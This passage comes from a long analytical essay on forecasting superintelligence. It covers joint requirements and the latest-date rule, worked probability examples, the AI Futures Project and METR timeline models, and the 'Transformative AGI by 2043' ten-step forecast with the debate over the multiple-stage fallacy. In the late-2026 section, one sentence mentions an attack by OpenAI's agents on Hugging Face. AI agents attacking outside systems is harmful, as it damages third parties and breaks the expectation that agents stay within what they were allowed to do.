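Compute is also a joint requirement, because a data centre needs chips, fast memory to feed them, electricity and permission to build. Extra chips are no use without power to run them. Cunningham and colleagues name power and capital as possible limits on further growth. They also report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

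If the supply of new compute stopped, progress would not necessarily stop. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, effective compute would take a little over six years to grow a thousandfold, compared with three years at the present rate of tenfold a year. That delay of about three years would be much longer if most algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs, and in the extreme case of min(A, T) × T it would last until somebody built more data centres. So compute is a strict requirement only if algorithms depend on scale more strongly than anyone has yet demonstrated.

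### A genius in slow motion

Suppose a company builds a machine that reasons better than any expert on every subject but thinks a thousand times more slowly than a person. A question that would take a person an hour takes the machine about six weeks, and an eight-hour task takes it eleven months.

Whether a machine that thinks about a thousand times slower than a human is a superintelligence depends on whether doing a task better includes doing it in time. The machine is too slow to hold a conversation or stop a cyberattack. But if mathematicians have failed to solve a problem for a century, and the machine needs only a month of thought at human speed to solve it, it will finish in about 83 years, which is less time than they have spent. It would almost certainly fail the DeepMind survey's test, which allows about a year per problem, because in a year it does less than nine hours of thinking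 at human speed.

More chips would help only to a limited extent. If each copy of an AI ran at a thousandth of human speed, a thousand copies could together do as much thinking as one person in the same time, provided they could divide up the work. But some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If a tenth of a task has to be done in sequence, even an unlimited number of copies would take 100 times as long as a person.

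Better algorithms and hardware might solve the problem within a few years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious factor of 4 a year for the cost of the underlying computing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If the whole improvement went into speed, the machine would match a person's speed in five years. It might take longer, because some savings come from serving many users on the same chips, which doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

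Until then, the company should ask the machine questions where one good answer saves a lot of work, such as which large experiment to run next. If each experiment takes six weeks, the machine can give an hour's worth of thought to the last result while the current experiment runs. Its slowness would then cause little delay, because the researchers would be waiting for the chips anyway.

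## How joint requirements change the expected date

If superintelligence needs several things that people can work on at the same time, it arrives when the last of them is finished. Similarly, if a machine computes while an experiment runs, each round of work takes as long as the slower of the two.

### The latest-date rule

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄ be the dates when continual learning, checkable performance, physical grounding and compute each reach the level that superintelligence requires. If it needs all four and nothing else, it arrives at

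T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

Suppose the four requirements are met in 2029, 2030, 2032 and 2038, with compute last. Superintelligence then arrives in 2038, even if the other three each take five years longer. If a fifth requirement is met at date T₅ and the other dates don't change, superintelligence arrives at max(T, T₅), where T is 2038. Adding a real requirement therefore can't make the date earlier.

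Forecasters usually have probabilities instead of dates, but the rule still applies. The chance of meeting all four requirements by some year can't be higher than the chance of meeting the least likely one. Someone who thinks superintelligence requires continual learning, and gives continual learning a 40% chance by 2032, can't consistently give superintelligence a 50% chance by then.

One extra condition can make people's forecasts much later. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, requiring economic deployment as well as ability puts the median date 69 years later. In the previous year's survey, the difference was 104 years. Some of this difference may come from how the questions were framed, since different framings can shift the estimate for a single milestone by 10 to 15 years.

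Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If AI could also become superintelligent by a route that avoids all four requirements, superintelligence would arrive by whichever route was completed first, so an extra route can never delay it. The DeepMind survey treats its four pathways as alternatives.

### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that researchers work on four independent requirements at once, and that each has an exponentially distributed waiting time with a median of 4 years. This means that a requirement they haven't yet met always has an even chance of being met in the next four years, however long they have already spent on it. The chance of meeting it within t years is

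F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/4)

which is 50% after four years, 75% after eight and 87.5% after twelve. Because the requirements are independent, the chance of meeting all four within t years is F(t) multiplied by itself four times. The joint median is the time at which that chance reaches one half:

[1 − 2^(−t/4)]⁴ = 1/2

1 − 2^(−t/4) = (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.841

2^(−t/4) ≈ 0.159

t ≈ 4 × log₂(1/0.159) ≈ 10.6 years

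Each requirement has to be 84% likely before the chance of having all four reaches 50%.

If any one of the four were enough, the chance of still having none after t years would be 2^(−t/4) to the fourth power, or 2^(−t), which falls to one half after one year. If researchers had to meet them in sequence, the total wait would follow a gamma distribution with a median of 21.2 years. This is longer than 16 years, the sum of the four medians, because an unusually long wait adds more to the total than an unusually short one can subtract.

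| What superintelligence needs | Median wait |
|---|---|
| Any one of the four | 1.0 year |
| One particular requirement | 4.0 years |
| All four, pursued in parallel | 10.6 years |
| All four, solved in sequence | 21.2 years |

A requirement that researchers have already met drops out of the calculation, because multiplying by a probability of 1 changes nothing. With three requirements left, the parallel median is 9.1 years. With two it is 7.1, and with one it is 4. The number of requirements on a list is therefore a poor guide to the delay. Ten requirements, nine of them already met, delay superintelligence no more than a single unmet one. Even when none have been met, doubling the number from four to eight raises the median only from 10.6 to 14.4 years.

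On average, the first solution takes 1.4 years, the second another 1.9, the third another 2.9 and the last another 5.8. When three of the four problems have been solved, after about six years, nearly half the total wait is still to come on average, though an observer might conclude that the fourth solution must be close.

The exponential distribution makes the delay look large because it leaves each date very uncertain. If each requirement were instead equally likely to arrive at any time between three and five years from now, the median for each would still be 4 years, but the joint median would be only 4.7 years. If all four were certain to arrive in exactly four years, there would be no extra delay. So the less sure a forecaster is about each date, the more delay they should add for requirements met in parallel. When requirements must be met in sequence, their waits add up even if the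 length of each is known exactly.

### When the requirements depend on each other

Suppose each of the four requirements has a 50% chance of being met by 2032. If they are independent, the chance of having all four by then is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If they always arrive together, it is 50%. The separate forecasts are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to work out the joint chance. The joint chance could even be below 6.25% if the requirements compete, for example because money spent on robots can't be spent on chips.

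Reality is probably somewhere between independence and always arriving together. Imagine that investment in AI has an even chance of staying high until 2032. If it does, each requirement has an 80% chance of being met by then, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each is still 50% likely overall, but the chance of having all four is now

½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 21%

That is more than three times the figure for independent requirements, although the requirements share only a source of money and none directly helps another. Multiplying the separate probabilities without allowing for the shared funding would make superintelligence look much less likely than it is.

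In the worked example, if the four waits were always equally long, the median would fall from 10.6 years to 4 for requirements met in parallel, and from 21.2 years to 16 for requirements met in sequence. A single advance that meets several requirements would make them arrive together, as would the common cause that Ding and Wang propose. A forecaster who gets the dependence right can still misjudge the separate probabilities.

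### How naming requirements can shorten a forecast

Listing the requirements for superintelligence can make a forecast earlier. Suppose a forecaster feels that today's AI lacks something important and guesses that it will take 15 years to find. She then lists four requirements, discovers that two are already met, and gives each of the others a median of 4 years. Her joint median is now 7.1 years. This is consistent with the latest-date rule, because the vague "something" already included everything on the list. But if she has left out a requirement, her new forecast may be too early.

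Listing the requirements can also change what people work on. Suppose one of the four has a median of 8 years and the other three have medians of 2, which gives a joint median of about 9.5 years. If researchers move some effort to the slowest requirement, so that its median falls to 5 years while the others rise to 2.5, the joint median falls to about 8.3 years. Superintelligence is then expected sooner, even though three of the four requirements are expected to take longer.

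Listing the requirements may also show that progress on one speeds up another. A reliable way to grade six-month projects would improve checking and give developers a signal for training models that learn on the job. If such a grader were developed, forecasters who hadn't expected it should move their dates for continual learning earlier.

Finally, the expected date depends on how much of each requirement is necessary. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for automating an AI company's coding after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. He had thought an AI would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people three years, and he lowered the task length to one year. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, as he now assumes, this change alone moves the date about six months earlier. He had assumed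 a doubling time of 5.5 months, and the faster pace also helped move his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Benchmarks and gaps

The AI Futures Project's models forecast when AI research will be automated, starting with coding, and treat much of the rest as a consequence, rather than taking the latest of four dates. In *Timelines Forecast*, the research behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer it has.

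One of their two methods, "benchmarks and gaps", has two steps. It starts by forecasting when AI will reach roughly the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. A curve fitted to past scores pointed to 2026. It then lists seven gaps between that system and a superhuman coder. Lifland, Jurkovic and forecasters from a company called FutureSearch estimated each gap in months of progress at the pace of 2024:

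| Gap | What the AI must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
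| Specialization | The exact projects of leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Many more copies, each much faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything missing from the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of these medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation draws a size for each gap from a wide range and adds up the draws, instead of adding the medians. Lifland's range for the time horizon gap is 2 to 144 months. The simulation then shortens the total because better AI speeds up research. The draws have a correlation of 0.7, so a run with one large gap tends to have others. For comparison, if the four requirements for superintelligence were correlated that strongly and each had a 50% chance of being met by some year, the chance of having all four by then would be about 27%.

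Each milestone repeats the one before and adds a difficulty, so each gap measures only the extra time needed. Adding the gaps is therefore different from the sequence case in the worked example, where researchers start separate problems one after another. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed how long it would take AI to cope without intermediate feedback, scaled that up to cover tasks that are very hard to evaluate, and then kept only 10% to 50% of the result because work on the earlier milestones would have covered the rest. Had he added the full time for every problem, he would have counted much of the work twice. Adding only the extra waits gives the date when the last problem is solved, just as 1.4, 1.9, 2.9 and 5.8 years add up to the average parallel wait in the example.

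This model's medians for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. A month after publication, Lifland moved his from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest correction, for diminishing returns to research, accounted for eight months of that shift. In December 2025 he and his colleagues disclosed a bug that had exaggerated the speedup from AI and made the median about nine months too early. Neither correction changed the list of gaps, so the date depended heavily on how AI would speed up work on those gaps.

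Someone quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at judging which capabilities a task requires, so they keep finding new gaps after crossing the ones they listed. Someone else replies that, although people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, it was usually clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding. The row for other gaps is meant to cover gaps that people failed to list, but its size is a guess, and FutureSearch's guess is almost three times Lifland's.

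FutureSearch's post *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives a median date of January 2032 within the model and November 2033 once its forecasters took everything else into account. They thought that working inside a model made it hard to consider every factor.

### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the list of gaps with three stages. In the first, AI automates coding until it could replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second, it acquires the research taste of the best human researcher, which means skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. AI can then do all AI research, and the third stage lasts until it reaches superintelligence. In the model, superintelligence requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, in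 virtually all cognitive tasks.

The stages come in order, but progress on them overlaps. AI's research taste improves while it is still learning to code, so the second stage is short if its taste is already good when the first stage ends.

Shortages also work differently from the latest-date rule, because they slow progress without stopping it. The model combines inputs with the kind of production function economists use for labour and compute. The settings given in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) imply elasticities of substitution of about 0.33 between coding tasks and about 0.87 between labour and compute. At 0.87, with labour and compute weighted equally, unlimited labour could make research about a hundred times as fast without extra chips. At 0.33, being extremely good at most coding tasks does little to make up for being bad at the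 rest.

METR's own model is stricter. It allows no substitution between tasks at all, which makes every task in AI research a joint requirement. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, people concentrate on the others, so the labour available for each remaining task rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

This is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. Each further step towards full automation increases it by more than the last, but AI never reaches 100%.

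In this model, AI never automates every task, but the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. Much of that growth comes from compute, because extra labour has strongly diminishing returns. With a typical setting, a hundredfold increase in labour alone raises research output only about 2.5 times. Still, the model shows that a joint requirement for full automation can delay it indefinitely with little effect on research in the meantime.

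In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the model again in August. Their forecast for automated coding had relied on the length of task that AI can complete, and nobody knew what length would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using the speedup that AI gives programmers. The model takes a weighted mixture of the three dates rather than the latest, because they are estimates of the same event, not of three separate events that must all happen.

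The speedup method is simple enough to do by hand. The AI Futures Project assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the excess over one doubles every five months, and that automated coding corresponds to a speedup of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

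The team's forecasts have since moved earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace every human AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

### What the models leave out

Of the four requirements for superintelligence, only compute has a full place in all of these models:

| Requirement | Benchmarks and gaps | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model |
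|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | No gap of its own; partly in specialization | No separate part | No separate part |
| Checkable performance | A gap for work without ready-made tests | Partly, through research taste | No separate part |
| Physical grounding | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Very large compute | Sets the pace of progress; also in cost and speed | Training and experiments | Sets the pace of progress |

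A forecast of coding can reasonably leave out physical grounding, because coding needs none. The omission is harder to defend in the AI Futures Model, which continues to superintelligence and, as its developers acknowledge, translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. Superintelligence arrives only when the last requirement is met, so if it needs physical experience that AI research doesn't supply, the model's date is too early. The developers worry more that the date is too late, because the model also ignores the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips.

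Kokotajlo discusses continual learning more directly than the other omissions. He considers the lack of it one of the two most plausible limitations of current methods, along with models needing far more data than people do to learn something. He isn't sure that AI has to overcome either limitation to automate AI research, because frequent retraining and large collections of files might substitute for continual learning. He expects a better way to learn to follow soon after AI greatly speeds up research. If he is right, superintelligence still requires continual learning, but the date of continual learning depends on the date of automated research, so forecasters don't need to estimate it separately.

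A requirement can also affect a forecast without appearing in the model. If poor memory already limits how much coding agents help programmers, the measured speedup is lower, and a forecast extrapolated from it partly accounts for the problem. Halstead makes this argument about AI that reasons badly or doesn't do what its developers want. But he adds that if these faults are harder to fix than a lack of technical skill, they could slow progress more in future than they have so far, and the extrapolated date would then be too early.

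The August revision added a requirement that the team had overlooked. When researchers find a better training method, they have to train a new model with it before they get the full benefit. Halstead suspects that there are other such steps that nobody has thought of, so in a quarter of his simulations he makes the period from automated coding to AI that matches the best experts last at least six months. He also sets a maximum of two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations, because AI that automates chipmaking could still drive progress if software research stalls.

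## Multi-step forecasts and the multiple-stage fallacy

Halstead worries about steps that forecasters leave out. Trying to include every step can lead to the opposite mistake, because multiplying enough probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list ten steps and estimate a 0.4% chance. The paper is a good test of the method because it gives a probability for every step and its critics examined those probabilities in detail.

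### A ten-step forecast

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote the paper for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a semiconductor physicist by training, worked at OpenAI.

The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean that by 2043 the AI must already be working on a large scale and cost no more than $25 an hour, including training and any robot body. They call this transformative AGI. An AI that was as intelligent as a person and wrote bestsellers and well-cited papers wouldn't count if it cost too much to run. In this respect the bar is higher than for superintelligence under the plain definition, which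 sets no price.

Each probability below assumes that the steps above it have succeeded. The right-hand column gives the nearest of the four requirements for superintelligence.

| Step | Probability | Main reason for doubt | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Nobody knows how, though progress is promising | None in particular |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take years of practice and feedback | Continual learning |
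| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Costs may have to fall 100,000-fold | Very large compute |
| Cheap, capable robots are widely available | 60% | Robots still fail at basic tasks | Physical grounding |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | New factories take years | Very large compute |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Governments may react to lost jobs and threats to security | None |
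| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | An advanced AI might advise people to slow down | None |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, a centre of chipmaking | None |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Engineering a dangerous pathogen is getting easier | None |
| Depression does not derail progress | 95% | Investment might dry up | None |

The product is

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

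The five technical steps alone give about 1%, and the chance of then avoiding all five derailments is 38%.

The learning step is about speed more than memory. People take 20 to 30 years to master a skilled profession, mostly by acting and seeing what happens, and a faster computer doesn't make the world respond sooner. An AI chef that improves a soufflé recipe after each attempt still has to wait for each soufflé to bake. The step therefore combines continual learning with part of the claim about slow experiments. Checkable performance has no step of its own, but it matters here because the paper attributes the slow progress of self-driving cars to costly feedback.

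The least likely step, at 16%, is that running costs fall far enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second. That is far more than some other researchers think, and it would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on the best chips of 2023. They expect the price of computing to fall only 10- to 100-fold by 2043, so most of the saving has to come from AI that needs much less computation than a brain. They are very unsure how much it will need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten bands, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation or less to a hundred thousand times as much or more. Nearly all of the 16% comes from the cases in which a thousandth of a brain's computation is enough.

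The steps on robots and chip production concern the size of the economy that AI would have to serve. To do a tenth of the world's work, AI might need 40 million new robots a year, each costing about $200,000 and lasting 20,000 hours. A superintelligence could still exist during a shortage of robots, though it could do less. One critic pointed out that an expensive superhuman AI could be just as dangerous as a cheap one. Leaving out the steps on running costs and robots raises the estimate to about 4%, and leaving out chip production as well raises it to 9%. These figures are rough because the later probabilities are conditional on the omitted steps having succeeded.

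The forecast is also less dismissive of AI than its title suggests. The same framework gives 41% by 2100.

### Why multiplying is valid

The method rests on the chain rule of probability. For any events A₁ to Aₙ,

P(all of them) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the others)

This holds whether or not the events are independent. In the earlier example about investment in AI, where each of four requirements had a 50% chance, the chance of meeting all four was 21%, not 6%. The chain rule gives the right answer because each success makes it more likely that investment stayed high. Once researchers have met one requirement, the chance of the next is 68%. After two it is about 76%, and after three about 79%:

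0.5 × 0.68 × 0.765 × 0.791 ≈ 0.21

Conditioning can also lower a probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI would make war more likely, because a rival that expected its army and exports to become worthless might attack. They also assume that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than people do today, which raises the probability of that step.

### Yudkowsky's objection

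Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that forecasters regularly misuse this formula, and he calls the result the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, an August 2015 article by the American election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump an even chance at each, which works out at about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

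In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) quotes and then disputes Yudkowsky's explanation of what went wrong in Silver's Trump forecast. Yudkowsky thinks Silver's main error was probably failing to condition each stage on Trump having survived the earlier ones. If Trump had already survived four stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, and his chance at the fifth would have been well above a half. Even forecasters who know this find it hard to adjust far enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

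The error can be very large. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in a gloomy theory on which each of ten steps has a 50% chance, and 20% confident in a hopeful theory on which each has a 95% chance. Her estimate for the first step is 59%. If she uses 59% for every step, she gets 0.5% for all ten. The correct answer is

0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 12%

Nine successes in a row would leave her almost certain that the hopeful theory was right, so she should give the tenth step a 94% chance. Few people would give 94% to a step they would put at 59% on its own. The example exaggerates the problem for a list as varied as the 2043 one, because no single theory covers both algorithms and pandemics.

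Yudkowsky also thinks people prefer middling probabilities. Over ten steps, that preference largely decides the result:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 58% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The ten estimates for 2043 have the same product as ten steps at 58% each. Hardly anyone can tell whether an unfamiliar event is 90% or 95% likely, yet using 95% instead of 90% at every step raises the result from 35% to 60%. Someone who wants a low answer can also get one by adding steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they argue that their low answer is still correct.

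Finally, forecasters may overlook other routes to the outcome. If another route exists, the chance of completing the listed steps is only part of the total probability. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, but it became the main criticism of the AGI forecast.

### Are all ten steps necessary?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they considered other routes and made their steps general enough to cover them. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic called the case needlessly conjunctive, meaning it requires each of several things to go well when only their combined effect matters. Suppose five independent quantities each follow a bell curve. Their total has an even chance of being above its average, but the chance that all five are above theirs is only 1 in 32. Similarly, very good algorithms could make up for mediocre chips, and a very capable AI could manage with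 clumsy robots.

Sanders replied that he and his co-author had used conditional probabilities. As the critic pointed out, that doesn't answer the objection. The chain rule gives the correct chance that all five quantities are above average, but they didn't all need to be. Sanders's answer about chips was better. The estimate for chip production already averages over a wide range of computing needs, so the possibility of efficient AI raises that estimate. They disagreed about the No substitution premise. The forecast allows some substitution between algorithms and chips but very little elsewhere.

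Critics made a similar point about learning. One thought that running 10,000 copies of an AI in parallel would cut learning time at least tenfold. Sanders agreed that this would work for anything an AI can simulate, but he struggled to imagine thousands of copies learning to be swimming instructors by practising on children.

The brain comparison fared worse. If driving uses 1% of a brain, the paper's figures imply that a self-driving car needs 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second, but actual cars were using about 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his estimate, because the cars still handled new cities and strange situations much worse than people do. That distinction is fair, but it can't easily explain a gap of at least 10,000-fold.

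Another objection concerned the estimated 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war. The estimate relies heavily on the danger to chip factories in Taiwan, but it is supposed to assume that the world has already expanded chip production enormously, which would probably make Taiwan less important. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that he might have relied too much on where factories are today.

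The same critic noticed that the list includes five kinds of event that could derail AGI and none that could rescue it. An international race, an investment boom, or an expensive AGI that made key scientific breakthroughs might do so. If each of these has a 5% chance of rescuing a project that is behind schedule, the forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%. Sanders said it was very reasonable to include such events. However, the critic acknowledged that a project decades behind schedule would be much harder to rescue than a promising one is to derail.

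Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve itself. He expected AI tools to speed up research roughly in line with the past, until they came close to transformative AGI.

### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so it holds despite these problems. A forecaster who has left out a route to the outcome, or failed to condition each step on the earlier ones, can correct the mistake and still multiply. Defenders of the method have joked that the real fallacy is using the phrase "multiple-stage fallacy" to dismiss any forecast with several steps.

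Yudkowsky had used one of Kaufman's posts as an "egregious" example. In it, Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman answers that he did condition each estimate on the earlier ones, that he could see only one realistic route, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. But he concedes that it is very hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and to absorb what that would mean, and that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. An earlier version of his list had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

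Kaufman mainly argues that two examples don't show that a method fails. Businesses often multiply in this way, for instance to estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers. Kaufman says these estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the total directly. Breaking a forecast into steps also helps people avoid underestimating how long their plans will take. He asked readers for more cases where the method had succeeded or failed, but the collection was still small in 2023.

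Multi-step forecasts are easier for websites, because a business can count how many visitors complete each step. No such data exist for how often people invent the algorithms for AGI. Silver's forecast is weak evidence against the method, since events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty.

There is some evidence that forecasters who don't list the steps are too optimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars and judged that 27 had already proved too optimistic and that it was too early to judge the other four. But eight of the 31 came from the head of Tesla, so this isn't a representative sample of forecasters.

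### Too many routes

The mirror-image error is to list too many ways for something to happen. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If there are ten independent routes and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Here, a preference for middling probabilities raises the total estimate. To keep it below 10%, a forecaster would have to give every route only about 1%, and few people will assign so low a probability to a route they have just described.

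People seldom do this calculation openly. They more often call a case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes is enough, and leave the listener to imagine a high total. The DeepMind survey's four pathways to superintelligence could be described this way, but having four is no protection against a chip shortage if it would block them all. The calculation about putting AGI back on course has the same weakness, because nearly all of its 14% comes from three guesses of 5%.

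Some of these mistakes are easy to catch by comparing overlapping estimates. In an example from Kaufman, someone estimates a 50% chance of war, a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China. Those numbers are consistent only if any war would be against both countries.

### The ten estimates in late 2026

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly raises the five technical estimates. The authors gave algorithms 60% because AI had long struggled with walking, driving and reading X-rays, which persuaded them that something fundamental was missing. General-purpose models have since controlled robot arms without training for the task. That raises the estimate, though AI that can't learn a job may still lack something fundamental.

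The evidence on learning speed is more mixed. Models went from unreliable addition to research mathematics in three years, much faster than a person learns. That raises the 40% estimate for skills with quick automatic checks, but there is little reason to change it for jobs whose results take months or years to appear.

The 16% for running costs now looks much too low. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days for each project and used less than $1,500 worth of Claude. Even if an agent worked for only a tenth of that time, it cost about $100 an hour, not counting the computers for its experiments. Its papers failed, so it was no substitute for a human researcher, but it cost far less than $250,000 an hour. At the recent rate of decline, the price of AI performance falls a hundredfold in two to three years.

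Robots have become more capable, which raises the 60% for robots. But factories install only about 600,000 industrial robots a year, and output would have to double six times to reach 40 million. The 46% for chips and power should rise too, because the world's stock of AI chips has been more than tripling each year and cheaper AI needs fewer of them. Cancelled data-centre projects count against that estimate, and slightly against the 70% for avoiding regulation. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also counts against the 70%, because it gives governments another reason to step in. War, pandemics and depression had not stopped the growth in AI spending by late 2026, and fewer years remain in which they could, so those three estimates rise a little. There is little evidence yet on whether an advanced AI would advise people to slow down.

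Suppose the estimates rise to 90% for algorithms, 60% for learning speed and 70% each for running costs and chip production, and the other six stay the same. The forecast then rises to about 6%, fifteen times the original. Anyone who still finds that far too low has to argue that some steps are unnecessary, or that success in one would make others nearly certain. AI that can do AI research is the step usually proposed as having that effect.

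## Whether one advance could remove several bottlenecks

Two advances could each help with several of the four requirements. One is AI with human sample efficiency, which needs no more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. The other is AI that can do AI research without human help. If either is likely, forecasters can't safely estimate the dates for meeting the four requirements separately, because a single discovery would bring several of them forward.

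### A learner that needs few examples

If LeCun's figure of 400,000 years of reading is right, a large language model trains on at least 10,000 times as much text as a forty-year-old has read.

A learner that learned as much from each page as a person does would greatly reduce the work of checking. Training on six-month projects looked hopeless when it took 160,000 attempts, or 80,000 years of work. If twenty attempts were enough, twenty copies could finish them in six months, and a panel of experts could grade the results by hand. The panel would still have to agree on which results were good, and a learner practising five-year plans would still wait five years for the result of each attempt.

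A more sample-efficient model would also be easier to teach on the job. One laboratory's slides might contain enough examples to teach it what a macrophage looks like there, so nobody would have to build a training process for that task. But the model might still forget old skills. Learning more from each example could simply mean a larger step η in the formula for forgetting, and a larger step does more damage when an old skill and a new one conflict. Sample efficiency would therefore provide continual learning only if the same method also protected old skills.

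Robots could learn from fewer demonstrations, and an artificial scientist could learn more from each experiment. Neither would make the experiments themselves any faster.

The saving in compute is harder to predict because the learner might need more compute per page. If it used a ten-thousandth of the text but a thousand times as much compute per page, training would take a tenth of the compute. Reducing training compute also wouldn't supply the chips needed to run millions of copies.

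### AI that does AI research

Automated AI research wouldn't meet any of the four requirements by itself, but it could find ways to meet them. Some copies of the AI could work on forgetting while others worked on grading, robot control or more efficient algorithms. The projects wouldn't be completely separate, because they would compete for the same chips.

| Requirement | Human sample efficiency | Automated AI research |
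|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Eases it, and removes it if old skills survive | Could remove it, because a computer can test learning and forgetting |
| Checkable performance | Eases it, with fewer attempts to grade | Eases it through better graders, but leaves results that take years |
| Physical grounding | Eases it, with fewer demonstrations and experiments | Eases it through better robot models and simulators, but leaves slow experiments |
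| Very large compute | Probably eases training, but leaves the need for chips to run copies | Eases it through efficiency, but leaves the supply of chips and adds to demand |

Automated research may depend on solving part of the checking problem. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for their projects but drew poor conclusions and ignored good criticism. If developers can't train that kind of judgement without a better way to grade research, they need the better grading method before they can automate research. Patel would reply that measuring whether a new recipe trains a better model is mostly enough.

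The two advances also overlap. Patel now expects automated research to produce the better learner, so a forecaster who treats them as independent routes to an early date will count some of the probability twice.

### The worked example with a shared advance

In the earlier illustration, four independent requirements each had a median wait of 4 years, and the median wait for all four was 10.6 years. Now suppose each requirement is solved at the same rate as before, but half of that rate comes from an advance that solves all four at once and half from an advance that solves only that requirement.

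Halving the rate of an exponential wait doubles its median, so there are now five independent waits with a median of 8 years each. One is for the shared advance and four are for the separate ones. The chance that any particular one of the five hasn't happened after t years is

u = 2^(−t/8)

A requirement remains unmet only if both its own advance and the shared one are missing. The chance of that is u × u = 2^(−t/4), as before, so the median time to meet each requirement is still 4 years.

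The whole set is incomplete only if the shared advance is missing and at least one of the four separate advances is missing too. At the joint median, the chance of this is one half:

u × [1 − (1 − u)⁴] = 1/2

u ≈ 0.526

t = 8 × log₂(1/0.526) ≈ 7.4 years

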